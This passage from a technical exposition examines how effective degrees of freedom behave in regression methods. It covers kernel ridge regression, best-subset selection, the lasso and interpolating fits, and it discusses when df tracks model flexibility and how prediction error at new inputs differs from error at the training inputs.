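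More points allow larger contrasts. Take ten evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1 and a Gaussian kernel, with df = 5.

At the narrow-bandwidth end of the curve, λ = 1 and all ten factors are 0.5. The fit predicts half the observed output at each observed input and zero almost everywhere else.

As the bandwidth grows, the ratios between successive eigenvalues of K grow too. The λ that gives df = 5 then lies between the fifth and sixth eigenvalues, far from both, so five factors approach 1 and the other five approach 0. Barthelmé and colleagues prove that the limiting fit is ordinary polynomial regression, here the least-squares quartic, which has five coefficients.

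Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The two fits then have these fixed-input errors.

| True function f | Quartic (very wide kernel) | Halved outputs (very narrow kernel) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 0.135 | 0.363 |
| sin(2πx) | 0.547 | 0.225 |

The quartic reproduces a constant without bias, but the sine completes two full cycles on the interval and a quartic is not flexible enough to follow it. Efron's theorem gives the same optimism in all four cases, 2 × 0.09 × 5/10 = 0.09, so the prediction errors differ only because the expected training errors differ.

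This weakens the defence of df that worked for interpolating fits. When df is below n, even the agronomist who will reuse the same plots and doses has to choose between settings with the same df, and in this example the better setting depends on f.

Fits with different df can also make the same predictions at new inputs. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) observes that regularisation in effect adds a spike to the kernel at zero distance. The algebra is short. Define a new kernel that equals k(x, x′) when x and x′ differ and k(x, x) + λ when they coincide. Its matrix of similarities between training inputs is K + λI, so interpolating with it (no further regularisation) gives

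f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

at every x outside the training set. That is the ridge prediction. At the training inputs, however, the spiked kernel reproduces the outputs exactly, so its df is n. In the two-point case with ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.44, the ridge fit has df = 1 and the spiked fit has df = 2, yet both predict 0.83 at the midpoint. If new inputs never coincide with old ones, the two fits have the same new-input error.

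### When matching df does match the fit

Fits with equal df are sometimes very similar. Barthelmé and colleagues took a fit with df = 5 and followed the curve of settings with that df to the limit of infinite bandwidth, where the method becomes a polynomial or a spline. With a Matérn kernel (a family with adjustable smoothness, which includes the Laplace kernel), the limiting fit was very close to the original, even though the original kernel was far from flat. The match was looser with a Gaussian kernel. For both kernels, the fits along one curve converge at very wide bandwidths, so the choice among them matters little there.

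A stronger result holds when the second setting is the size of a random subsample instead of a bandwidth. Du and Patil (2024), in *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations*, compare ridge regression on all n points, with strength λ_full, to ridge regression on k randomly chosen points, with strength λ_sub. They prove that in large samples the two have matching df when

(1 − df/n) × (1 − λ_sub/λ_full) = 1 − k/n

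where df is that of the full-data fit. If the full-data fit has df/n = 0.2, a subsample of 60 per cent needs half the regularisation. A subsample of 20 per cent needs none, and df then equals k.

Along a path of equal degrees of freedom (df), the coefficients also agree, in the sense that any fixed weighted sum of them, such as the prediction at a given input, has the same limit. A fit to a single subsample is noisier than the full-data fit, but Du and Patil show that averaging over M subsamples shrinks the extra error in proportion to 1/M. Their formula also predicted the equal-df paths accurately for features taken from ResNet-50, a pretrained image-recognition network.

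The proof assumes, roughly, that the choice of points is unrelated to the directions in which the features vary. Random subsampling meets this condition in many cases, where it has the same effect as a larger λ. Changing the bandwidth, however, alters the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K. The harm from the ambiguity therefore depends on whether the second setting changes the pattern of shrinkage or only its overall strength.

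### Methods with one setting

A df value is unambiguous if the method has only one setting, or if the analyst has already fixed the bandwidth for good reasons. Each df then corresponds to a single λ, so specifying one is equivalent to specifying the other.

An analyst cannot tell from the effective number of parameters (df) alone which value to use. If the outputs contain no noise, one-nearest-neighbour regression has a fixed-input error of zero, and the best df is n. If f is constant and the outputs are noisy, averaging all n of them is best, and the best df is 1. The inputs can be identical in the two cases, so the analyst cannot calculate the best df from the inputs alone.

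*Sharp analysis of low-rank kernel matrix approximations* (2012) works out the same dependence for kernel ridge regression. The best λ depends on how fast the eigenvalues of K decay and how fast the expected outputs' components along the eigenvectors decay. An analyst can compute the eigenvalues from the inputs, but not the components, because they depend on the expected outputs, which the regression is used to estimate. The paper also finds that a kernel with too large a space of functions predicts worse than it should, even at its own best λ. Fixing the bandwidth therefore makes df unambiguous, but the chosen bandwidth may give the wrong curve-fitting method.

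### Criteria with the outputs removed

In Theorem 2 of their paper on supervised learning without outputs, Allerbo and Schön prove that two natural criteria computed from S always select an extreme amount of regularisation. The theorem covers ridge regression on any set of features, and therefore kernel ridge regression.

The derivation starts with criteria that use the outputs, then replaces the outputs with uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. Averaging over these numbers leaves an expression that depends only on S.

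Generalised cross-validation is one of the two candidates. Let a_i = λ/(μ_i + λ) be the fraction that the fit removes along the i-th eigenvector of K, and let c_i be the component of y along it. The ordinary score is

n × (a_1²c_1² + … + a_n²c_n²) / (a_1 + … + a_n)²

Under the random outputs, every c_i² has the same average. Apart from a constant, the score becomes

(a_1² + … + a_n²) / (a_1 + … + a_n)²

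By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when all the a_i are equal. Unless the eigenvalues are all the same, the a_i differ at every finite λ. They all approach 1 as λ grows, so the criterion selects infinite regularisation whatever the inputs.

The other candidate matches variances by picking the λ at which the fitted values have the same mean square as the outputs. Without the outputs, this amounts to bringing the average of the squared shrinkage factors, (1 − a_i)², as close to 1 as possible. Any positive λ lowers the average, so the criterion always selects λ = 0. The same is true without squaring the factors, when the quantity to minimise is 1 − df/n. At λ = 0 the criterion is zero for every bandwidth at which K is invertible, so it cannot distinguish between the three curves that interpolate the ten sine points.

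The theorem does not apply to ordinary generalised cross-validation because real outputs do not have equal components in every direction. For example, if two inputs with ρ = 0.9 have outputs of 3 and 1, the squared component is 8 for the common level and 2 for the difference. Replacing both squared components with their average, 5, gives the average score for pure noise of the same size.

| λ | Score with outputs 3 and 1 | Average score with noise |
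|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 3.65 | 9.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 6.80 |
| Approaching infinity | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With the real outputs, the score is lowest at λ = 0.5, where df is 0.96, but when noise replaces them, the score keeps falling as λ goes to infinity. Infinite regularisation is the right choice for noise with mean zero, because the true function is then zero everywhere. The formula works properly in both cases, but replacing the outputs with noise removes the evidence that there is anything to fit.

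Allerbo and Schön also tested the output-free score on real data, with 500 training points and ten repetitions. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variance in the test outputs that the predictions explain. For kernel ridge regression, ordinary ten-fold cross-validation reached a median R² of 1.00 on energy use in steel production, 0.79 on a city's power consumption and 0.76 on the critical temperatures of superconductors. Output-free generalised cross-validation scored 0.00 on all three, which is no better than always predicting the mean.

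The theorem extends to models trained by gradient descent, where a short training time acts like a large λ. Selecting by the output-free score then means not training the model. The theorem's last part concerns variance matching at new inputs instead of training inputs. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the selected λ is finite, and it is also positive if the largest eigenvalue of K is below n. The failure is therefore specific to criteria that use neither the outputs nor the weights at new inputs. A df computed in advance uses neither, and it avoids the extremes only because the analyst supplies the target.

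### Model complexity and function complexity

Two fits with the same df can come from kernels of very different flexibility. In their paper on measuring complexity, Allerbo and Schön describe this as a difference between the complexity of a model and the complexity of a fitted function. A model here is the set of functions that a kernel or a list of features can produce, and training selects one of them. The model only sets an upper limit on that function's complexity.

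In kernel ridge regression, the bandwidth changes the kernel, so it affects both kinds of complexity. The regularisation strength λ affects only function complexity. Since the effective number of parameters (df) depends on both settings, it is classed as a measure of function complexity.

For model complexity they propose a measure based on how similar the features are at different inputs. First scale the kernel so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself:

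k̄(x, x′) = k(x, x′) / √(k(x, x) k(x′, x′))

The feature-similarity complexity is then

1 − E[k̄(x, x′)²]

where x and x′ are independent draws from the distribution of inputs. With a finite data set, the average over all pairs of different training inputs replaces the expectation. The measure is 0 if the features are the same at every input, because the model can then only produce constants. It is close to 1 if the features at different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so that the prediction at one input places almost no restriction on the prediction at another. For Gaussian and other Matérn kernels, Allerbo and Schön prove that it falls strictly as the bandwidth grows, and reaches 0 at infinite bandwidth.

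With two training inputs and a Gaussian kernel, the measure is 1 − ρ², which happens to equal λ² when df = 1. It is 0.19 for the wide kernel with ρ = 0.9 and almost exactly 1 for the narrow kernel with ρ = 0.0001, although both fits have df = 1.

The two measures can even rank fits in opposite orders. In an appendix, Allerbo and Schön plot two Gaussian kernel ridge fits, one with a shorter bandwidth and heavier regularisation than the other. The short-bandwidth fit has the higher feature-similarity complexity and the lower df. Two training points are enough to reproduce the reversal:

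| ρ | λ | Feature-similarity complexity | df |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.90 |

The paper concludes that feature-similarity complexity correctly identifies the more complex model and df does not. That is a fair conclusion about models, but it is no reason to prefer the new measure for choosing a fit. At a given bandwidth, feature-similarity complexity has the same value for λ = 0, which interpolates the data, and for a λ so large that the fit is nearly zero. Those two fits give very different predictions, and df clearly distinguishes them.

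Together, the two numbers remove the ambiguity for a Gaussian kernel and a given set of distinct inputs, because the feature-similarity complexity fixes ℓ and df then fixes λ. The analyst still has to decide which pair of values to aim for, and a higher value of either measure is not always better or always worse. Among the three interpolating bandwidths in the sine example, feature-similarity complexity is highest at 0.01 and lowest at 1.3, but the curve that predicts well uses the middle bandwidth, 0.16.

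## When the count does not track flexibility

When we choose a model by its df, we assume that a larger df means a more flexible method. This holds for ridge regression but fails for many methods whose weights depend on the outputs.

Flexibility has a definite meaning when a method minimises the training error over a set of allowed fits, where a fit is a list of n fitted values. If one set contains another, the method with the larger set is more flexible, and its training error is never higher. Janson and colleagues argue that a measure of complexity must at least not fall as the set grows, and they show that df can.

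### A fit with only two values

In one example, a single observation y comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a method predicts either −a or a, whichever is nearer to y. The method's df follows from the covariance definition.

1. By symmetry the average fit is 0, so Cov(y, ŷ) = E[yŷ].

2. The fit has the same sign as y, so yŷ = a|y|.

3. The mean of |y| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Since σ² = 1,

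   df = a√(2/π)

For a = 10, the two-value method has df = 7.98. A method that can predict any number copies y and has df = 1. The second method can produce both of the two-value method's fits and many others, yet the two-value method's df is about eight times as large. It is also about eight times the number of observations.

*When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (Kaufman and Rosset, 2013) uses the same example with allowed values of −1 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The df depends only on the ratio a/σ, so it is also about 8 there.

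The large value comes from the jump at zero. If y moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the fit moves from −10 to 10. Stein's lemma does not account for this, because the derivative of the fit is zero everywhere except at the jump. Tibshirani extends the lemma to fits with jumps by adding each jump's height times the probability density of y at that point. Here the height is 2a and the density is 0.399, which gives 0.80a again.

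The extended formula also covers other true means. With a = 10, df is 7.98 when the mean of y is 0, 4.84 when it is 1, and 0.09 when it is 3. The df of this method therefore depends on the unknown true mean, unlike that of a linear smoother.

### Keeping the better of two coefficients

Janson and colleagues begin with a more familiar task, fitting two observations with unit noise variance. Each observation has its own coefficient, but the method may use only one. Least squares then fits the observation that is larger in absolute value exactly and predicts zero for the other.

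Estimating both coefficients has df = 2, and estimating one chosen in advance has df = 1. One would expect using the data to choose between them to give a df between 1 and 2, and it does when both true means are zero. For that case, Hansen and Sokol (2014), in *Degrees of freedom for nonlinear least squares estimation*, calculate a df of 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64.

Now let both means equal a large number A. The outputs are A + ε_1 and A + ε_2, and the method keeps whichever has the larger noise term. The kept output contributes its noise times its fitted value to the sum of covariances, and the other contributes nothing. With m for the larger of the two noise terms,

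df ≈ E[m(A + m)] = A·E[m] + E[m²] = 0.564A + 1

For a model with one nonzero coefficient and two observations, df is about 6.6 at A = 10. At A = 10,000, the formula gives 5,643, and Janson and colleagues estimated 5,630 from 100,000 simulated draws, with a standard error of 26.

They prove that df can also grow without limit for any closed set of allowed fits that is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a closed set is not convex, some point outside it has two nearest points in the set. When the true means lie at such a point, even tiny noise determines which of the two the method selects. As the noise level σ falls, the covariance between outputs and fits then shrinks only in proportion to σ. The definition of df divides this covariance by σ², so df grows like 1/σ.

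The theorem shows that there is a bad location for the true mean, but the true mean may not be near it. In the two-value example, df is already close to zero when the true mean is three standard deviations from the jump.

### The cost of searching for features

Best-subset selection tries every set of k features and keeps the one with the smallest training error. The fits it allows form a non-convex set, because the average of two fits that use different features generally uses more than k features.

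Janson and colleagues simulated a reversal, in which smaller models have a higher df than the full model, using 50 observations and 15 random features. All the features had equal true coefficients, and the signal's standard deviation was seven times that of the noise. With all 15 features there is nothing to select, so df is exactly 15. For several smaller subsets, df was above 15. Forward stepwise selection, which adds the most helpful remaining feature at each step, showed the same pattern. Janson and colleagues generated a few designs before finding one with a marked reversal, so the simulation shows that reversals occur in ordinary-looking data but not how common they are.

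Tibshirani calls the excess of df over the expected number of selected features the "search degrees of freedom". In one simulation with 20 observations and 10 correlated features, best-subset selection kept a little under 3 features on average and had a df of about 9, so the search accounted for about two thirds of the df.

An exact formula exists when the features are orthonormal (uncorrelated and equally scaled) and the method charges a fixed price per feature instead of fixing k. It then keeps every estimated coefficient larger in size than some threshold t and sets the others to zero. With θ_i for the true coefficients, φ for the standard normal density and σ = 1,

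df = E[number kept] + t × Σ[φ(t − θ_i) + φ(t + θ_i)]

The second part comes from the search. Each estimate jumps by t when it crosses t or −t, and φ gives the density at those two points.

Tibshirani evaluates the formula for 100 observations and 100 features. If every true coefficient is zero, the df added by the search peaks at 48 when the method keeps 31.7 features on average, for a total df of about 80. If ten coefficients equal 8 and the rest are zero, the search adds almost no df when the method keeps ten features on average, because it finds the same ten every time. When it keeps five on average, the search adds over 30, because many sets of five fit about equally well. If all 100 coefficients equal 8 and the method keeps half of them, df is about 369, compared with 100 for least squares on all 100 features.

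Hansen and Sokol prove that the degrees of freedom (df) are at least k when the method selects a fixed number k of features. *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (2016) proves that df is strictly greater than the expected number of selected features when the method instead penalizes each selected feature.

Regression trees also have a search cost. A tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average output in each. If the analyst fixed the regions in advance, df would equal the number of leaves. In *Degrees of Freedom: Search Cost and Self-consistency*, Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023) estimated df for trees whose splits were chosen using 100 simulated observations.

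| Leaves | df, 1 feature | df, 5 features | df, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

Offering the tree more features raises df even though the number of fitted averages stays the same, but restricting the search does not always lower df. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) studies forward selection that considers only a random sample of the features at each step. A smaller sample never raises df if each step of ordinary forward selection adds less df than the step before, but it can raise df when this condition fails.

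### When a tighter constraint raises df

The lasso also selects features, but it shrinks the coefficients it keeps. It minimises the squared training error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets some of them to exactly zero. With Gaussian noise and a fixed λ, its df equals the expected number of nonzero coefficients. As Tibshirani explains, the covariance added by the search exactly cancels the covariance removed by the shrinkage. But in the adaptive lasso, where the data determine a separate penalty weight for each coefficient, the number of nonzero coefficients no longer gives df, and *Degrees of Freedom in Penalized Regression* (2025) derives a different unbiased estimator.

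Even for the ordinary lasso, a larger λ can mean a larger df, because a coefficient that was zero can become nonzero as λ grows. Kaufman and Rosset built an example with three features and 1,001 observations and simulated it 5,000 times. The df and the training error were both higher at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.1, so the fixed-input error was necessarily higher too.

The lasso's constrained form, which caps the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, showed the same reversal. Its set of allowed fits is convex, so convexity does not guarantee that df falls as the constraint tightens. A two-dimensional example shows why. The first output varies uniformly between −1 and 1, and the second is fixed at 2. One method fits the nearest point on the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the other fits the nearest point in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, which contains the segment. The segment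 method copies the first output exactly, so the covariance between that output and its fit is 0.33. The disc method pulls each point towards the centre, which makes the fit's first coordinate vary less and cuts the covariance to 0.16. The reversal persisted when Kaufman and Rosset used normal noise in both outputs.

One group of researchers found this problem by accident while working on an algorithm for isotonic regression, which requires that the fit never fall as the inputs rise. Their inputs were three genes with three variants each, which gave 27 combinations, so the full fit had an effective number of parameters (df) of about 27. Stopping the algorithm early should have given simpler fits, but in many of the simulations some of the early fits had a clearly higher df than the full fit.

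Kaufman and Rosset prove that df cannot rise under either of two sets of conditions:

- Both methods are linear smoothers with symmetric smoother matrices, the noise is uncorrelated with equal variance, and for every list of outputs the more regularised fit is the nearest point in a smaller convex set.
- The more flexible method is ordinary least squares, and the other minimises the same squared error over a convex subset of the least-squares fits, with normal noise of equal variance.

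A constrained lasso or ridge fit never has a higher df than least squares on the same features. The constraint limits the fit to a convex subset, and finding the nearest point in that subset is equivalent to fitting by least squares and then moving to the nearest allowed point. The second step never moves two fits further apart, so no fitted value can become more sensitive to its own output, and by Stein's lemma df cannot rise. This result does not show which of two constrained fits has the higher df.

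### Still the right penalty

These examples are all consistent with Efron's theorem, which covers any fitting method. The two-value fit with a = 10 and a true mean of 0 has an expected training error of E(10 − |y|)² = 85.04. A fresh output is independent of the fit, so the fixed-input error is 1 + 100 = 101. The difference is 15.96, twice the method's 7.98 effective parameters. An analyst who treated the method as having one free parameter would add only 2 to the training error and expect an error of about 87.

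Undercounting also leads to poor model choices. Hansen and Sokol simulated a system of ten linear differential equations in which 28 of 100 possible parameters were nonzero, and searched for a model by forward selection. Models with about 28 parameters had the lowest true error. They also estimated the error using two penalties that left out the flexibility added by this search, one based on the number of nonzero parameters and the other on the derivatives from Stein's lemma. With either penalty, the estimated error was lowest at about 37 parameters.

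Software can also use the wrong df. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) build a curve by adding hinge-shaped pieces one at a time, and the usual programs apply generalised cross-validation with a df set by a rule of thumb. Wang and colleagues found that the actual df generally differed from the assumed value, and that correcting the assumed value improved the fits in their simulations.

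So df is the right correction for fixed-input error in these cases, but it should not be interpreted as a number of free parameters. Janson and colleagues, who subtitle their paper "A Flawed Metaphor", consider the name "somewhat misleading" because it suggests the size of a model. They also object to treating df as a measure of how hard a method fits the data, but *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still describes df as the "aggressiveness" of a fitting procedure. The two-value fit does not fit aggressively, since it misses its only observation by 9.2 on average, yet it has a df of 8 because even a very restricted method can respond strongly to noise.

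Penalties based on Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension always grow with the set of allowed functions, but Kaufman and Rosset point out that the resulting worst-case bounds are often very loose.

### Methods where df does fall with regularisation

The effective number of parameters tracks flexibility in ridge regression with a single penalty λ fixed in advance, because every shrinkage factor falls as λ grows. Kaufman and Rosset show that ridge regression's optimism also falls as λ grows, even when the noise variance differs between observations. The count tracks flexibility for the same reason in smoothing splines and in kernel ridge regression at a fixed bandwidth. It also tracks flexibility in least squares with features added in an order chosen beforehand, and in k nearest neighbours, where df = n/k falls as k grows.

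Whether the count tracks flexibility can depend on the form of the penalty. Constrained ridge regression caps the sum of squared coefficients instead of adding λ times that sum to the training loss. For any one data set, some λ gives the same fit, but that λ changes with the outputs, so the constrained method is not a linear smoother. Kaufman and Rosset give an example with unequal noise variances in which loosening the cap first raises the method's optimism and then lowers it.

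Choosing λ from the data has a similar effect. An analyst who computes Cp for many values of λ and keeps the smallest score uses the outputs to pick the smoother matrix, so the trace at the chosen λ is no longer the df of the whole procedure. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, explain that the smallest score tends to underestimate the error because the analyst chose it for being low. *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrects an error in that work and gives guarantees on the extra df for any linear smoother tuned in this way.

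## What changes when predictions are made at new inputs

Efron's theorem makes df the right penalty for predicting fresh outputs at the training inputs, but most users of regression need predictions elsewhere. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, extended the idea of optimism to that case. New-input optimism is the expected new-input error minus the expected training error, and it has three parts:

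new-input optimism = fixed-input optimism + excess bias + excess variance

Excess bias is the average squared bias at new inputs minus the average squared bias at the training inputs. Excess variance is the same difference for the variance.

The fixed-input error and the new-input error each equal σ² plus squared bias plus variance, so they differ by the excess bias plus the excess variance. Each optimism is the corresponding error minus the same training error, so the two optimisms differ by the same amount.

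### The three terms for a linear smoother

For a linear smoother, the weight vectors and the true function f determine everything except the factor σ². Take a given set of training inputs and a random new input x_0. In a form equivalent to the one that Luan and colleagues derive, the terms are:

- fixed-input optimism: 2σ² tr(S)/n
- excess bias: E[(s(x_0)·**f** − f(x_0))²] − ‖S**f** − **f**‖²/n
- excess variance: σ² × (E‖s(x_0)‖² − tr(SᵀS)/n)

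Here tr(SᵀS)/n is the sum of squared weights averaged over the training inputs. The df of the fit, tr(S), appears only in the fixed-input optimism. The other two terms depend on s(x_0), the weights used to predict at a new input x_0, and the excess bias also depends on f.

For least squares, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that neither excess term is ever negative on average over the training inputs, whatever the distribution of the inputs and whatever the form of f. If the inputs are normally distributed and p is below n − 1, the excess variance has an exact value:

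excess variance = (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

It does not depend on how the features correlate or on whether f is linear. With 100 training points, it is negligible for a small model but dominates for a large one.

| Features p (= df) | Fixed-input optimism | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20σ² | 0.01σ² |
| 50 | 1.00σ² | 0.52σ² |
| 90 | 1.80σ² | 9.10σ² |

An analyst who uses Cp to compare the 50-feature and 90-feature models adds penalties of 1.0σ² and 1.8σ², but the optimism at new inputs is at least 1.5σ² and 10.9σ², respectively. Any excess bias adds to this optimism. In a simulation with 100 points, 50 features and a nonlinear f, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the excess bias was larger than the bias at the training inputs.

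Regularisation can make prediction error lower at new inputs than at training inputs. Ridge regression never has negative excess bias, but its excess variance is negative under heavy shrinkage. When λ is very large, the prediction at an input x weights each training output by roughly the inner product of x with that output's input, divided by λ. A training input has a large inner product with itself, so its prediction puts a large weight on its own noisy output, which adds variance that predictions at new inputs don't have. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 300 points with 100 standard normal features and no signal. For λ above about 250, the variance was lower at new inputs than at training inputs, and the ratio of the first to the second approached 0.75 as λ grew. With no signal there is no bias, so the error was also lower at new inputs.

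The result about bias extends to every linear smoother that minimises squared error plus a roughness penalty, including smoothing splines and kernel ridge regression. For these smoothers, the average fit is the best penalised fit to the true values at the training inputs, so it cannot be expected to match f better at new inputs than at the training inputs. Nearest neighbours differs in that its variance is σ²/k at every input, so its excess variance is zero and only the bias changes.

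### An interpolating fit whose new-input error vanishes

Call the part of the expected error above σ² the excess error. At the training inputs it is σ² for every interpolating fit, all of it from variance. At new inputs it is

E[(s(x_0)·**f** − f(x_0))²] + σ² E‖s(x_0)‖²

The variance part differs between two familiar fits. One-nearest-neighbour regression puts a weight of 1 on one output, so noise contributes σ². Joining the points with straight lines puts weights of 1 − z and z on the two neighbouring outputs, where z is the fraction of the way across the gap. The average of (1 − z)² + z² over the gap is 2/3, so noise contributes about 0.67σ². More data does not lower either figure, because each prediction still uses the same number of outputs.

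Patil and colleagues point out that an interpolating fit can do much better at new inputs, where its excess error can tend to zero while its fixed-input excess error stays at σ². This requires the prediction at a typical new input to average many outputs, even though the fit passes through each one. A crude example is a fit that predicts y_i at each training input x_i and, everywhere else, the average of the outputs at the k nearest training inputs.

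Suppose there are 10,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, the slope of f never exceeds 1, the noise variance is 1, and k = 100. A new input's 100 nearest neighbours all lie within about 0.01 of it, so the squared bias is at most about 0.0001, and the variance is 1/100. The excess error is therefore about 0.01 at new inputs, compared with 1 at the fixed inputs. If the number of inputs n grows and k grows as its square root, the excess error at new inputs goes to zero.

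This fit jumps at every training input, and nobody would use it. The spiked kernel described earlier, which interpolates the training data but predicts like ridge regression at all other inputs, has the same defect. Whether standard methods that interpolate can also predict well depends on the noise, the dimension of the inputs and the kernel.

### Thirty features or a hundred

The simplest standard method of this kind is minimum-norm least squares. When there are more features than data points, it picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The coefficients are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and the method is the same as kernel ridge regression with the linear kernel, K = XXᵀ, and λ = 0.

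Two analysts have the same 20 training points with 100 features, all independent standard normal variables. The true function is a weighted sum of the first 30 features, with squared weights that add up to 1. One analyst fits minimum-norm least squares to the first 30 features, and the other fits it to all 100. Both fits pass through the 20 points, so both have df = 20.

1. *Bias.* Averaged over the noise, the fitted coefficients are the projection of the true ones onto the space spanned by the n training rows. That space has n of the p possible dimensions, and with normal features its direction is uniformly random. On average, it captures a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true coefficients and misses 1 − n/p.

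2. *Variance.* The weight vector is s(x_0) = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx_0. Averaging its squared length over x_0 gives the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. For normal features, the mean of this inverse is the identity matrix divided by p − n − 1, so the expected trace is n/(p − n − 1).

The excess error is therefore

(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1)

which is 0.33 + 2.22σ² with 30 features and 0.80 + 0.25σ² with 100.

| Noise variance σ² | 30 features | 100 features | Always predicting zero |
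|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.237 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Which of the two fits is better depends on the noise variance and switches at about 0.24. In Rosset and Tibshirani's terms, both fits have a fixed-input optimism of 2σ². The smaller model has an excess bias of 0.33 and an excess variance of 1.22σ², and the larger model has an excess bias of 0.80 and an excess variance of −0.75σ².

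A score that doesn't use the outputs cannot choose the better fit in every row. The feature matrix can be identical at σ² = 0.1 and at σ² = 0.5, so such a score ranks the two fits the same way at both noise levels, and one of the rankings is wrong. This applies to df, which gives the two fits the same value, and to any more sophisticated summary of the weights at new inputs.

Knowing σ² would not be enough either, because the crossover depends on the ratio of noise to signal. If the squared coefficients added up to 4 instead of 1, the smaller model would be better up to σ² = 0.95. Which features carry the signal also matters. Suppose the squared coefficients added up to 1 again, but half of that sum came from features 31 to 100. The 30-feature fit could not use that half, which would act as extra noise with a variance of 0.5. Even with σ² = 0, its excess error would be 0.17 + 0.50 + 1.11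 = 1.78, against 0.80 for the larger model.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove the large-sample version of the formula. The features need not be normal, but they must be independent, with equal variance and slightly more than four finite moments. As n and p grow with p/n approaching γ > 1, the excess error approaches

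r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

where r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. For the ratios in the example, 1.5 and 5, this gives 0.33 + 2σ² and 0.80 + 0.25σ², and the crossover moves slightly, to 0.27. They explain the falling variance by the size of the coefficients. With more columns available, the method can reproduce the same outputs with smaller coefficients, so noise moves the predictions less. The cost is that the 20 training rows span a smaller share of the feature space.

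In this setting, neither analyst should be interpolating. Hastie and colleagues show that when the features are independent and have equal variance, ridge regression at its best λ always beats the minimum-norm fit in large samples. This changes when the features are correlated and the signal lies mainly along the directions in which they vary most. In their example, a few hidden variables drive all the observed features, and the best λ tends to zero when there are many more features than data points.

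### How high dimensions help interpolating kernels

Kernel regression on real data sometimes behaves like that second case. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) trained Gaussian kernel ridge regression to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. Each pair had roughly 10,000 training images. Of the three values they tried, λ = 0, 0.1 and 1, λ = 0 gave the lowest test error for all 45 pairs. As λ increased, the share of test variance left unexplained rose from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.7 per cent for 0 and 1, and from 10.2 to 11.6 to 18.1 per cent for 4 and 9.

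Their explanation is that a curved kernel in high dimensions supplies its own regularisation. Consider a kernel of the form h(x·x′/d), where d is the input dimension and h is a smooth curve. Two different inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so x·x′/d is close to zero and h is nearly a straight line over the range that matters. When an input meets itself, x·x/d is close to some positive number τ, and there the curve has left the line. The diagonal of K therefore contains an extra amount,

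h(τ) − h(0) − h′(0)τ

For example, if h(t) = exp(2t) and τ = 0.5, then h(τ) is 2.72 and the line would reach 2, so the extra amount is 0.72.

This extra amount works like the spike in the spiked kernel, but it comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. The fit therefore predicts much like ridge regression with a nearly linear kernel away from the data, even though λ is zero.

Liang and Rakhlin turn this into an upper bound on the new-input excess error, under these assumptions:

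- The dimension d grows in proportion to n.
- The inputs are a linear transformation of vectors with independent, identically distributed entries, whose size is limited.
- The noise variance is bounded.
- The kernel is bounded, smooth near zero and not linear.
- The true function belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates.

The theorem covers kernels based on inner products, and the authors say that it extends to kernels based on distance, such as the Gaussian.

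The bound has a variance part and a bias part, and lowering one tends to raise the other. In one set of calculations, with 100 dimensions and 500 points, Liang and Rakhlin varied how evenly the inputs spread over the dimensions, which changes the built-in regularisation. The values below omit constant factors.

| Built-in regularisation | Variance bound | Bias bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14.29 | 0.08 |
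| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.62 |

Both parts can be small at once if the inputs vary in only a small fraction of the dimensions. High dimension alone is not enough, because if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, as with independent normal features of equal variance, the actual variance is large and interpolation does badly.

The digits also have little label noise, since most people would agree on which digit an image shows. With σ² near zero, the variance part hardly matters, so the experiment cannot show how well the built-in regularisation copes with heavy noise. The experiment also used a single bandwidth, but Liang and Rakhlin expected that varying it would bring back "the familiar picture of the bias-variance trade-off", even though every fit interpolates. They called it an interesting and difficult question whether the right bandwidth could give the best possible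 rate of learning.

### One bandwidth in low dimensions

A method is consistent if its excess error at new inputs tends to zero as n grows. In low dimensions, interpolation with the standard kernels is not consistent for any choice of bandwidth. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proves this for the Laplace kernel when the dimension is fixed.

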